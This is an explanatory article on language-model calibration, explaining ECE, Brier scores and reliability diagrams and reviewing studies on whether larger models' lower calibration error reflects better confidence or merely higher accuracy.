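# Whether larger language models are better calibrated or only more accurate

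## Calibration, accuracy and the reported effect of model size

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. People use these models to answer questions, and researchers can also obtain from them a probability that each answer is right. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the answers are right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred answers a probability of 0.8, about eighty should be right. A reader who cannot check an answer may use its probability to decide whether to act on it, so a model that is wrong half the time at 0.9 can do more damage than one that is wrong half the time at 0.5.

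Researchers measure a language model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable weights of the network, in millions (M) or billions (B). Since 2022, many papers have reported that larger models are better calibrated than smaller ones. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this as a repeated finding of earlier work and cites four papers for it. But larger models also answer more questions correctly, and the usual calibration scores compare a model's confidence with its rate of correct answers, so a change in either can change the score.

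### Five numbers from ten answers

Confidence here means the probability, between 0 and 1, that a model assigns to its own answer being right. Accuracy, written *a*, is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p* from 0 to 1, a share *p* of the answers with confidence *p* is right. No finite test can check this exactly, because confidence varies continuously and few answers have the same value. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right.

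Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to five answers, 0.6 to three and 0.4 to two.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Difference | Difference × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Accuracy is 0.60. Mean confidence is (5 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.71. The overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test, is 0.11.

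Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between confidence and accuracy over the bins, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *M* is the number of bins, |B_m| is the number of answers in bin *m*, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. The last column of the table sums to an ECE of 0.19. This is larger than the overconfidence gap because the model is overconfident at 0.9 and slightly underconfident at 0.6 and 0.4. Those errors partly cancel in the gap, but ECE takes the absolute value in each bin before summing. The absolute value of the gap can therefore never exceed the ECE.

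The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *c* of each answer and the outcome *z*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

A right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The two wrong answers at 0.9 contribute 1.62 of the total of 2.85, and the score is 0.285. A model that gave 0.5 to every answer, and so gave no information about which were right, would get a better score of 0.25 on any test.

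A model can have low ECE even when its confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model had given 0.6 to all ten answers, its ECE would be zero, but a user couldn't tell which six to believe. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A common measure of it is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. With the example's original confidences, AUROC is 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so it can improve because of either.

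Expected calibration error (ECE) can be computed in several ways. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, while other researchers put an equal number of answers in each bin. Some score only the model's chosen answer and others score every option, which usually gives a different figure. Comparing model sizes within one paper is therefore safer than comparing ECE across papers.

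### How to read a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the table above, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of answers that were right on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration. Points below the line show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The ten answers give one point well below the line, at 0.9 across and 0.60 up, and two points a little above it. ECE averages the vertical distances from the points to the line.

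Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents. A point far from the line may represent a few answers or thousands, so the plot is often paired with a histogram showing how many answers fall at each confidence level.

Guo and colleagues used reliability diagrams to compare two image classifiers, a five-layer LeNet and a 110-layer ResNet. LeNet's bars lay close to the diagonal. The ResNet classified more images correctly, but its mean confidence was well above its accuracy. When they made a ResNet deeper or wider, its ECE rose even while its classification error fell. They suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee lower ECE, because confidence can rise faster than accuracy. Five years later,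 the first large studies of language models reported the opposite effect of size.

### Four ways of reading confidence from a language model

An image classifier outputs a probability for each class, whereas a language model outputs probabilities for tokens. Researchers have several ways to estimate from those the probability that an answer is right.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is option probability. The prompt gives a question and a list of lettered options and ends with the word "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including the letters. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, and that probability is the confidence. The method requires a list of options. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that without one, the model divides probability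 between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although they are the same answer.

Researchers can also use P(True) for open questions. They first obtain an answer, then ask the model in a second prompt whether that answer to the question is true or false, and record the probability of "True". Kadavath and colleagues found P(True) poorly calibrated when this second prompt contained no worked examples, with typical values near 0.5. Calibration improved when they added examples and, on short-answer tasks, also when they showed the model several of its own alternative answers.

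Verbalised confidence is a number that the model writes in its reply, such as "90%". It needs no access to token probabilities, so it works with commercial systems that do not expose them. Some researchers ask for words instead. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, offered seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and converted them into evenly spaced values between 0 and 1.

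Researchers measure sampled confidence by asking a model the same question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 replies per question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the 50 replies as the confidence. Accuracy here means the share of questions on which the most frequent answer is right, which can be higher than the share of single replies that are right.

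These methods can give very different results for the same model, so a claim that a model is well calibrated is incomplete without the method used. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the 27B version of Google's Gemma 3, before any post-training, on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They measured its confidence in each option separately. The ECE was 0.04 with P(True) and 0.52 with the verbalised percentage.

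### Base models and post-trained models

A claim about calibration also has to specify the model's stage of training. Base models are trained only to predict the next token of text. Post-trained models, which include the assistants that the public uses, are trained further on instructions, human preferences or rewards.

Training on next-token prediction penalises a model according to the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gives 0.7 to answers that are right only 60% of the time could lower its penalty by giving those answers less probability. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this training leads models to make such easy improvements, provided that the model can, in effect, predict its own answer before it starts to write. Rewarding a model for good answers does not create the same pressure to correct its probabilities. The argument has gaps, which they acknowledge,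 but it fits their finding that post-trained models are often overconfident where base models are not.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the difference directly for six pairs of open models, using option probabilities on MMLU. In the table below, the post-trained versions use their chat template, the markup that divides a text into user and assistant turns.

| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: ECE | Post-trained: accuracy | Post-trained: ECE |
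|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.07 | 69.1% | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.06 | 79.3% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.04 | 73.0% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.04 | 83.2% | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.06 | 58.1% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.10 | 74.5% | 0.25 |

In every row, post-training raised accuracy but worsened ECE. The training itself added 0.13 to ECE on average, and the chat template added another 0.03.

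In the table, the larger post-trained model in each family has higher accuracy and clearly lower ECE than the smaller one. Among the base models, accuracy rises with size by at least as much, but ECE barely changes in two families and rises in the third. Two sizes per family on a single test cannot establish a trend, but pooling base and post-trained models would hide this difference. The drop in ECE among post-trained models also does not hold for every measure of confidence. For post-trained Qwen3, the ECE of the verbalised percentage rose from 0.65 at 4B to 0.68 at 30B.

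### The results of 2022

The claim that larger models are better calibrated was first made about base models answering multiple-choice questions. In 2022, Srivastava and colleagues introduced BIG-bench, a very large collection of test tasks from many research groups, in a paper that examined the calibration of a wide range of models. Kadavath and colleagues summarise its result as calibration improving with model size. Their one-sentence summary does not include a comparison of models at equal accuracy, so it does not show what caused the improvement.

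Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic then made the most detailed early study. They tested four base models, with 800M, 3B, 12B and 52B parameters, and left out smaller ones because they did badly on many of the tests. The questions came from all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench and from MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), LogiQA (logic) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). They used the probability a model gave each option as its confidence, and computed ECE over ten bins with equal numbers of answers, counting only the option the model rated highest.

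On BIG-bench, ECE fell as models grew, and also when the prompt contained five worked examples instead of none. Calibration was poorer in BIG-bench's default format, which doesn't letter the options and requires the model to write out its choice in full. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration, and even the 52B model was biased against choosing that option. In a separate test, Kadavath and colleagues presented single answers, some correct and some not, and asked whether each was true. The 52B model's calibration curve followed the diagonal closely except near the ends, where the model was overconfident. They report that calibration improved with size in almost every case across all these variations.

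Kadavath and colleagues report that accuracy, like calibration, improved with model size, and they considered whether one might explain the other. They plotted ECE against accuracy, with one point for each BIG-bench task, after rescaling accuracy so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. They found no noticeable correlation and saw no obvious causal connection between accuracy and calibration.

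That plot compares tasks with each other, and tasks differ in subject, wording and number of options as well as in difficulty. It therefore cannot show what ECE a small model would have had if it had kept its confidence but answered as many questions correctly as a large one. Kadavath and colleagues did compare two models of roughly equal ability, but both were 12B models, trained on different data. The purpose was to find out whether a model can learn to predict which questions it in particular will get right. They did not compare a small model with a large one at equal accuracy.

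Kadavath and colleagues also had models use P(True) to judge their own answers to open questions in trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming. Larger models did better in most respects, but the Brier score on programming did not improve with size. The small models' programs were almost always wrong, and a model can get a very good Brier score on such a test by giving every answer a probability near zero. Kadavath and colleagues, whose paper made the size trend well known, note this dependence on accuracy in their figure captions.

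The paper also limited the claim to base models. In a short experiment, models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, looked very poorly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, a single adjustment that flattens all the model's probabilities, largely corrected this on three tests.

### What changes when calibration error falls

None of this makes the 2022 finding wrong. The 52B model's ECE was low, and since the overconfidence gap cannot exceed ECE, its mean confidence must have been close to its accuracy. But it is still unclear where the improvement over the smaller models came from. The change in the overconfidence gap from a small model to a large one is the change in mean confidence minus the change in accuracy. An overconfident model can therefore close its gap by lowering its confidence, answering more questions correctly, or both,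 so a smaller gap alone does not show that the larger model is more cautious.

In the ten answers above, the second route requires only one more correct answer. If one of the two wrong answers at 0.9 had been right, with every confidence unchanged, ECE would have fallen from 0.19 to 0.09 and the Brier score from 0.285 to 0.205. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the general point, covered in the next section, and conclude that raw scores do not fairly compare models of different accuracy.

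*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports verbalised confidence for several families of small models on TruthfulQA and on ARC, a set of science questions. In every family, accuracy rose with size and expected calibration error (ECE) fell. Median confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests, and the paper attributes the better calibration to accuracy rising towards a confidence that hardly changed.

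*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found no consistent improvement in calibration with size among models that answer questions about medical images. It reported both the overconfidence gap and binned calibration errors. Larger models tended to be more accurate, but the gap stayed high at every size. In 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, calibration error fell in eight and rose in seven. If accuracy rises and the gap does not shrink, confidence must have risen too, much as it did in the image classifiers of 2017.

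The split between the two causes may be different again for base models. Nakkiran and colleagues, who used sampled confidence on open questions, found that base models with under 1B parameters were already well calibrated when they answered without writing out their reasoning, which leaves little error for increased size to remove. Studies therefore need to determine, separately for each kind of model and each way of measuring confidence, whether confidence, accuracy or both changed when calibration error fell with size. This can't be determined from ECE alone, so a study also has to report at least mean confidence and accuracy at each size.

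## How higher accuracy lowers calibration error when confidence does not change

Consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence, *q*. All its answers fall into one bin, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is the distance between *q* and its accuracy *a*. In the Brier score, each right answer adds (1 − *q*)² and each wrong answer adds *q*². Yang and colleagues use this case to show how both scores depend on accuracy:

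$$\mathrm{ECE}=|a-q|,\qquad \mathrm{Brier}=a(1-q)^2+(1-a)q^2=q^2+a(1-2q)$$

With *q* fixed at 0.9, the formulas give these values:

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Between 50% and 80% accuracy, with confidence unchanged, ECE falls by three quarters and the Brier score by more than half. Each percentage point of accuracy lowers ECE by 0.01 until accuracy reaches 90%, the model's confidence level. Beyond that, the model is underconfident and ECE rises. The Brier score keeps falling up to 100% accuracy because its slope with respect to accuracy, 1 − 2*q*, is negative for any confidence *q* above 0.5. Below 0.5 the slope is positive, so a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.3 has a worse Brier score at 40% accuracy (0.25) than at 20% (0.17), although its ECE is 0.10 in both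 cases.

### When confidence varies between answers

Real models are more confident in some answers than in others. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to this case with two propositions. In both, they assume that two models answer the same questions and differ only in accuracy, so confidence in right answers has the same distribution for both models (mean μ₁, variance σ₁²), as does confidence in wrong answers (mean μ₀, variance σ₀²).

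Under this assumption the Brier score is a straight line in accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Brier}(a)=L_0+a\,(L_1-L_0),\qquad L_1=\sigma_1^2+(1-\mu_1)^2,\qquad L_0=\sigma_0^2+\mu_0^2$$

Here L₁ is the average penalty for a right answer and L₀ the average penalty for a wrong one. The proof splits the answers into right and wrong ones. Within each group, the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome is the variance of the confidence plus the squared distance of its mean from the outcome, which is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The score improves with accuracy whenever L₁ is smaller than L₀. Most models should meet this condition, because they have high confidence in their right answers and seldom have near-zero confidence in their wrong ones.

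ECE takes absolute values within bins, so it doesn't follow a straight line in general. The proposition for ECE therefore adds a condition: the bins are fixed, and every bin that contains answers is overconfident in both models. All the differences between confidence and accuracy then have the same sign, and ECE equals the overconfidence gap:

$$\mathrm{ECE}(a)=\bigl[\mu_0+(\mu_1-\mu_0)\,a\bigr]-a=\mu_0-(1+\mu_0-\mu_1)\,a$$

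The square brackets hold the mean confidence.

The more accurate model's ECE is lower by the difference in accuracy multiplied by (1 + μ₀ − μ₁). This factor cannot be negative, because μ₁ is at most 1 and μ₀ is at least 0.

For example, suppose both models give three quarters of their right answers a confidence of 1.0 and the rest 0.8, and give a quarter of their wrong answers 1.0 and the rest 0.8. Then μ₁ is 0.95 and μ₀ is 0.85. If one model has 50% accuracy and the other 80%, the ECE is 0.40 for the first and 0.13 for the second, and the Brier scores are 0.37 and 0.15. Both bins are overconfident in both models, as the proposition requires.

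In this example, mean confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.93 because the more accurate model has more right answers, and right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The two models don't differ in the confidence they give to right answers or to wrong ones. A small rise in mean confidence alongside accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model assigns more confidence to either kind of answer. If instead confidence on every question stayed the same while some wrong answers became right, mean confidence would stay at 0.90 and ECE would fall to 0.10.

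Yang and colleagues offer their assumption as a controlled limiting case and do not claim that real models differ only in accuracy. They also looked for the pattern in eight pairs of open models on five benchmarks. Three pairs compared a small model with a large one from the same family, and five compared a model with itself when it did more or less reasoning before the answer. Larger gains in accuracy tended to come with larger reductions in ECE, with a correlation of −0.67 over the 40 combinations of pair and benchmark. That fits the propositions, but we can't tell from a correlation how much of any one ECE difference came from accuracy. Their comparisons at equal accuracy, which a later section covers, address this more directly.

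### The ceiling on an overconfident model's error

A limit on ECE follows from the same reasoning. When every bin is overconfident, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, and mean confidence cannot exceed 1. So

$$\mathrm{ECE}\le 1-a$$

An overconfident model can have an ECE of up to 0.50 at 50% accuracy, but no more than 0.05 at 95% accuracy, even if it gives every answer a confidence of 1.0. An ECE of 0.04 is therefore good for a model that is right half the time, but close to the worst that overconfidence can produce in a model that is right 95% of the time. The 0.05 limit does not apply to underconfident models, whose ECE can be much higher at that accuracy.

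Guo and colleagues noticed something similar in 2017. Most of their networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%, but ECE was below 1% on two datasets, photographs of house numbers and Reuters news articles. The error rates on these datasets were also low, at 1.98% and 2.97% respectively. Guo and colleagues observed that the ratio of ECE to error rate was about the same there as on the other datasets.

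### Small models with nearly constant confidence

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, by Jianru Shen, median verbalised confidence hardly changed with model size, which makes it the closest real case to the constant-confidence model. Shen tested eleven post-trained models with 0.5B to 14B parameters on 1,271 ARC questions and 617 TruthfulQA questions. Shen prompted the models for an option letter and a whole-number confidence, then divided the confidence by 100. The right answer was always the first option in the original version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, so a model that always chose the first letter would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing.

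| Model | ARC: accuracy | ARC: ECE | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 22.4% | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 42.9% | 0.412 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 59.0% | 0.389 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 69.2% | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 78.5% | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 24.8% | 0.539 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 41.6% | 0.425 |
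| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 50.7% | 0.401 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 23.7% | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 41.2% | 0.541 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 67.1% | 0.262 |

The table also allows a rough estimate of mean confidence, which can exceed accuracy by at most the ECE and does so by exactly that amount if every bin is overconfident. For Qwen2.5 on TruthfulQA, accuracy plus ECE is 0.86 at 0.5B and 0.91 at 14B. Over that range, accuracy rose by 56 points and ECE fell by 50. For Gemma 3 on ARC, the sum is 0.94 at 1B and 0.96 at 12B. On these estimates, the largest models were no less confident than the smallest, so lower confidence does not explain their lower ECE.

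However, confidence was not completely constant. Qwen2.5 3B was 8.5 points more accurate on ARC than the 1.5B model, yet its ECE was slightly higher, probably because its confidence was also higher (the sum rises from 0.88 to 0.98). The sum falls to 0.92 at 7B, so lower confidence probably contributed to the large improvement in ECE at that step. Changes of this size are consistent with a median that stays between 0.80 and 1.00.

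Shen also measured how much correction each model needed, using temperature scaling. This method replaces a confidence *c* with

$$\hat c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\bigl(c/(1-c)\bigr)}{T}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A temperature *T* of 1 leaves confidence unchanged, and a higher one moves it towards 0.5. Shen chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on 200 separate questions from each test. For Qwen2.5 7B, this was 0.97 on ARC, almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.56. By the estimate above, the model's mean confidence was about the same on both tests (0.92 on ARC and 0.90 on TruthfulQA), but its accuracy was 19 points lower on TruthfulQA. For Gemma 3 4B, the chosen temperatures were 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA.

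In eight of the 22 combinations of model and test, the best temperature was 100, the upper end of the search range. Shen proves that this happens because no temperature can move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. If all of a model's confidences are above 0.5 and its accuracy, *a*, is below 0.5, its ECE after scaling is still more than 0.5 − *a*. For Qwen2.5 0.5B on TruthfulQA, this lower bound is 0.276, and the measured ECE after scaling was 0.283. Two such models with the same confidences but different accuracies have different lower bounds, so temperature scaling doesn't always remove the effect of accuracy from a comparison.

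A low ECE that comes from accuracy alone may also have little practical use. Gemma 3 12B had an ECE of 0.068 on ARC, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

Shen repeated the TruthfulQA test on three models with a reworded prompt. Median confidence stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 while accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%, so the result does not seem to depend on the prompt's exact wording. However, the result applies only to verbalised confidence in fairly small post-trained models on multiple-choice questions. Option probabilities can vary far more than the round numbers a model writes in its reply, and a base model's option probabilities may change differently with size.

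### Humanity's Last Exam

Confidence also fell in some newer models. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, and screened out questions that leading models could already answer. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested four OpenAI models that reason at length before answering on this test, and asked each to state its confidence as a percentage.

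| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap (points) | Calibration error | Calibration error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 85.0 | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 82.6 | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 58.9 | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34.7 | 34 | 36 |

The calibration error here is a root-mean-square (RMS) error, in percentage points. Because it squares the difference in each bin before averaging, large differences count for more than they do in ECE. An RMS error over the same answers could not be smaller than the overconfidence gap, yet the reported errors are up to three points smaller. The columns must come from slightly different calculations, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

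From o1 to o3, the overconfidence gap fell by 50.3 points, of which 12.3 came from higher accuracy and 38 from lower confidence. Accuracy explains even less of the difference in overconfidence between o4-mini and o3, which are only 2.2 points apart in accuracy but 22 points apart in mean confidence. From o1 to o3-mini, confidence rose by 3 points, so the gap shrank only because accuracy rose by 5.4. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in generation and training, and o3-mini answered only the questions without images.

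To test whether o3's lower confidence was informative, Han and colleagues then kept each model's answers but replaced its confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100. The resulting calibration errors, shown in the last column of the table, fell from 45 for o1 to 36 for o3. Because the confidences were random for every model, this nine-point improvement came from accuracy alone. With its own confidences, o3 had an error of 34, which was not significantly better than random. Its confidences were spread almost evenly over the whole range, and the bins with higher confidence did not clearly contain more right answers. On a test where most answers are wrong, a model can reduce its calibration error by stating lower confidences.

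The same four models also took GSM8k, a set of simple mathematical word problems. o1 answered 96.4% of them correctly, with a mean confidence of 100%. Its accuracy was 88 points higher than on Humanity's Last Exam and its confidence only 7 points higher, but its calibration error was 4 instead of 83. This comparison changes the questions instead of the model, and the calibration error follows accuracy almost exactly as it does in the constant-confidence formula.

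On the same problems, o3 was right 96.7% of the time but gave a mean confidence of only 84%, and its calibration error was 24. When Han and colleagues also asked the models to explain their confidence, o3's mean confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell to 9. Some of its caution on the harder test therefore looks like a general tendency to state lower numbers, though o3 was still much more confident on the easy problems than on the hard ones.

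More recent results appear on the test's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, which listed 55 entries in the autumn of 2026. All 22 entries with accuracy below 10% had a calibration error between 69 and 89, while the reported errors for entries above 30% ranged from 20 to 57. Error therefore tends to be lower where accuracy is higher, but it varies widely among entries with similar accuracy. The seven entries with accuracies between 18% and 22% had errors ranging from 34 to 72. Two entries near the top had almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but errors of 20 and 51. If the error is again close to the overconfidence gap, their mean confidences were roughly 67% and 97%.

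Newer models were not always better calibrated than o3. A wiki article on *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the February 2026 leaderboard, where OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had an accuracy of 31.64% and a calibration error of 49. Its accuracy was about 11 points higher than o3's, but its calibration error was also 15 points higher, so its confidence must have risen by considerably more than its accuracy.

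### Image classifiers that became more accurate and less calibrated

Studies of image classifiers also show this, with better control over what changed. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet with the more accurate ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and found an ECE of 4.85% for LeNet and 16.53% for ResNet.

Temperature scaling adjusts a network's confidence without changing which category it chooses, so accuracy stays the same. Scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.26%, so most of its error was a general overconfidence that one number could correct. LeNet's ECE after scaling was 2.02%, so the more accurate ResNet was also slightly better calibrated.

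Accuracy and calibration also changed in opposite directions during the training of a single network. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet and measured its loss on test images, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct category. Late in training, the network's probabilities got worse and this loss rose, even though the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%. In another experiment, they varied weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's parameters small. ECE kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

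In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families. They found no general tendency for newer or more accurate models to be badly calibrated. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Within most families, however, larger models made fewer errors but had slightly higher ECE on ordinary test images. The exception was a family trained on billions of images labelled with social media hashtags, in which larger models had both fewer errors and lower ECE.

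The effect of model size on calibration depended on the images. When Minderer and colleagues tested the models on images with added blur, pixelation and other damage, accuracy and calibration both got worse, but generally more slowly in the larger models. On badly damaged images, the larger models in most families had lower ECE than the smaller ones. Two studies of the same models could therefore report opposite effects of size if one used only clean images and the other used only damaged ones.

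One family of models came in versions first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. More data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. For one of the smaller models, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. The constant-confidence formula would have predicted a larger change as accuracy improved, so confidence must have risen by about the same amount as accuracy.

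A loss of accuracy can outweigh a gain in calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two models from one family in a setting where a model could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, and the other's ECE was 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty as long as the models declined no more than 70% of the cases, and the result was the same for the other families.

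Their study also describes how accuracy can affect measured ECE even when calibration is perfect. The share of right answers in a bin varies by chance, and ECE counts deviations in either direction as error. Suppose a bin holds 20 answers and the model's confidence in them equals the true rate of right answers. If that rate is 0.5, the observed share will differ from it by about 0.09 on average, compared with about 0.04 if the rate is 0.95. The more accurate model appears better calibrated because its results vary less.

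This effect grows as the bins get smaller, and it reversed the trend in one model family. The more accurate models had higher ECE with 15 bins of about 2,700 images each, but lower ECE with 5,000 bins of eight images each. Many language-model benchmarks have only a few hundred questions, so even ten bins may hold as few as 20 answers each.

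## Models near chance and tasks near perfect scores

A model that guesses at random among four options gets about a quarter of the questions right on a long test. If it gives every guess a confidence of 0.25, its expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore about zero. If it reports 0.60 instead, its ECE is about 0.35, and if it reports 0.90, about 0.65. A random guesser can thus come first or last in a calibration comparison, depending only on the confidence it reports.

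The Brier scores of these three guessers are 0.19, 0.31 and 0.61. No guesser can reach zero, but the Brier score has a related weakness. If a model gives every answer a confidence equal to its own accuracy, its Brier score is *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy. A model with 5% accuracy and one with 95% accuracy would both score 0.0475, even though neither model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

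Confidence can also match accuracy by accident in a real test. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026) asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models how many species various groups of birds contain. GPT-4o had the best ECE, but only because its nearly constant confidence happened to equal its nearly constant accuracy. The test was small, and its author calls it somewhat underpowered.

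ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use the Brier score of the honest guesser, 0.1875, as a baseline. They put 200 unpublished four-option questions to 15 commercial models and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. Five of the models scored worse than the baseline, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a Brier score of 0.367.

A quarter of the questions had answers that no model could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models tended to answer these with a confidence of 25%. That is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the prompt gave 25 as the figure for a random guess. The stronger models were right far more than 25% of the time, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others, and this made their Brier scores worse. A model that reports 0.25 and is right half the time scores 0.31, while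 one that reports 0.25 and guesses at random scores 0.1875.

### The lowest confidence that option probability allows

A model that states its confidence as a number can choose any value, but option probability has a lower limit if researchers rescale the probabilities of the option letters to add up to 1. With *K* options, the largest probability is then at least 1/*K*, so confidence in the chosen option is at least 0.5 with two options, 0.25 with four and 0.1 with ten. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, instead used the letter's probability among all possible tokens, which can be lower.

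When a model's answers are pure guesses, the share of right answers is 1/*K* at every level of confidence. No bin can then be underconfident, apart from chance variation, so

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\text{mean confidence}-\frac{1}{K}$$

When a model's accuracy is at chance, ECE measures only how unevenly the model spreads its probability over the options. On four-option questions, a model that puts 0.6 on one letter every time has an ECE of 0.35, and a model that spreads its probability almost evenly has an ECE near zero. A high temperature moves every option's probability towards 1/*K*, so temperature scaling can turn the first model into the second and remove the error without making its answers more accurate.

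Misleading options can push accuracy below chance. Suppose each question has four options, including a popular misconception, and a model picks the right answer only 15% of the time. Its confidence in the option it picks cannot fall below 0.25, so its ECE is at least 0.10 at any temperature. With *K* options and accuracy *a* below 1/*K*, the lower limit is 1/*K* − *a*. If larger models learned the misconceptions more thoroughly, this limit would rise with size. TruthfulQA consists of such questions, but Kadavath and colleagues did not find that larger models did worse on it when the prompt listed the options.

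### Pythia models on MMLU

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides the main example of a size trend near chance. Zhu and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70M to 12B parameters. Pythia's developers trained every model on the same text in the same order, so the models differ almost only in size. Zhu and colleagues computed ECE on three tasks, using ten equal-width bins.

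The first task was next-token prediction, which the models learn to do in training, on 100,000 samples of ordinary text. ECE was below 0.1 at every size and differed little between the smallest and largest models. In the second task, the models had to produce the first token of a name or other entity in 100,000 samples of text from Wikipedia. Accuracy and calibration both improved more clearly with size on this task.

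The third task was MMLU, with five worked examples before each question. Accuracy at every size was only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Yet ECE fell with each increase in size, while the models' confidences became lower and less spread out. Accuracy hardly changed, so the larger models had lower ECE because they were less confident.

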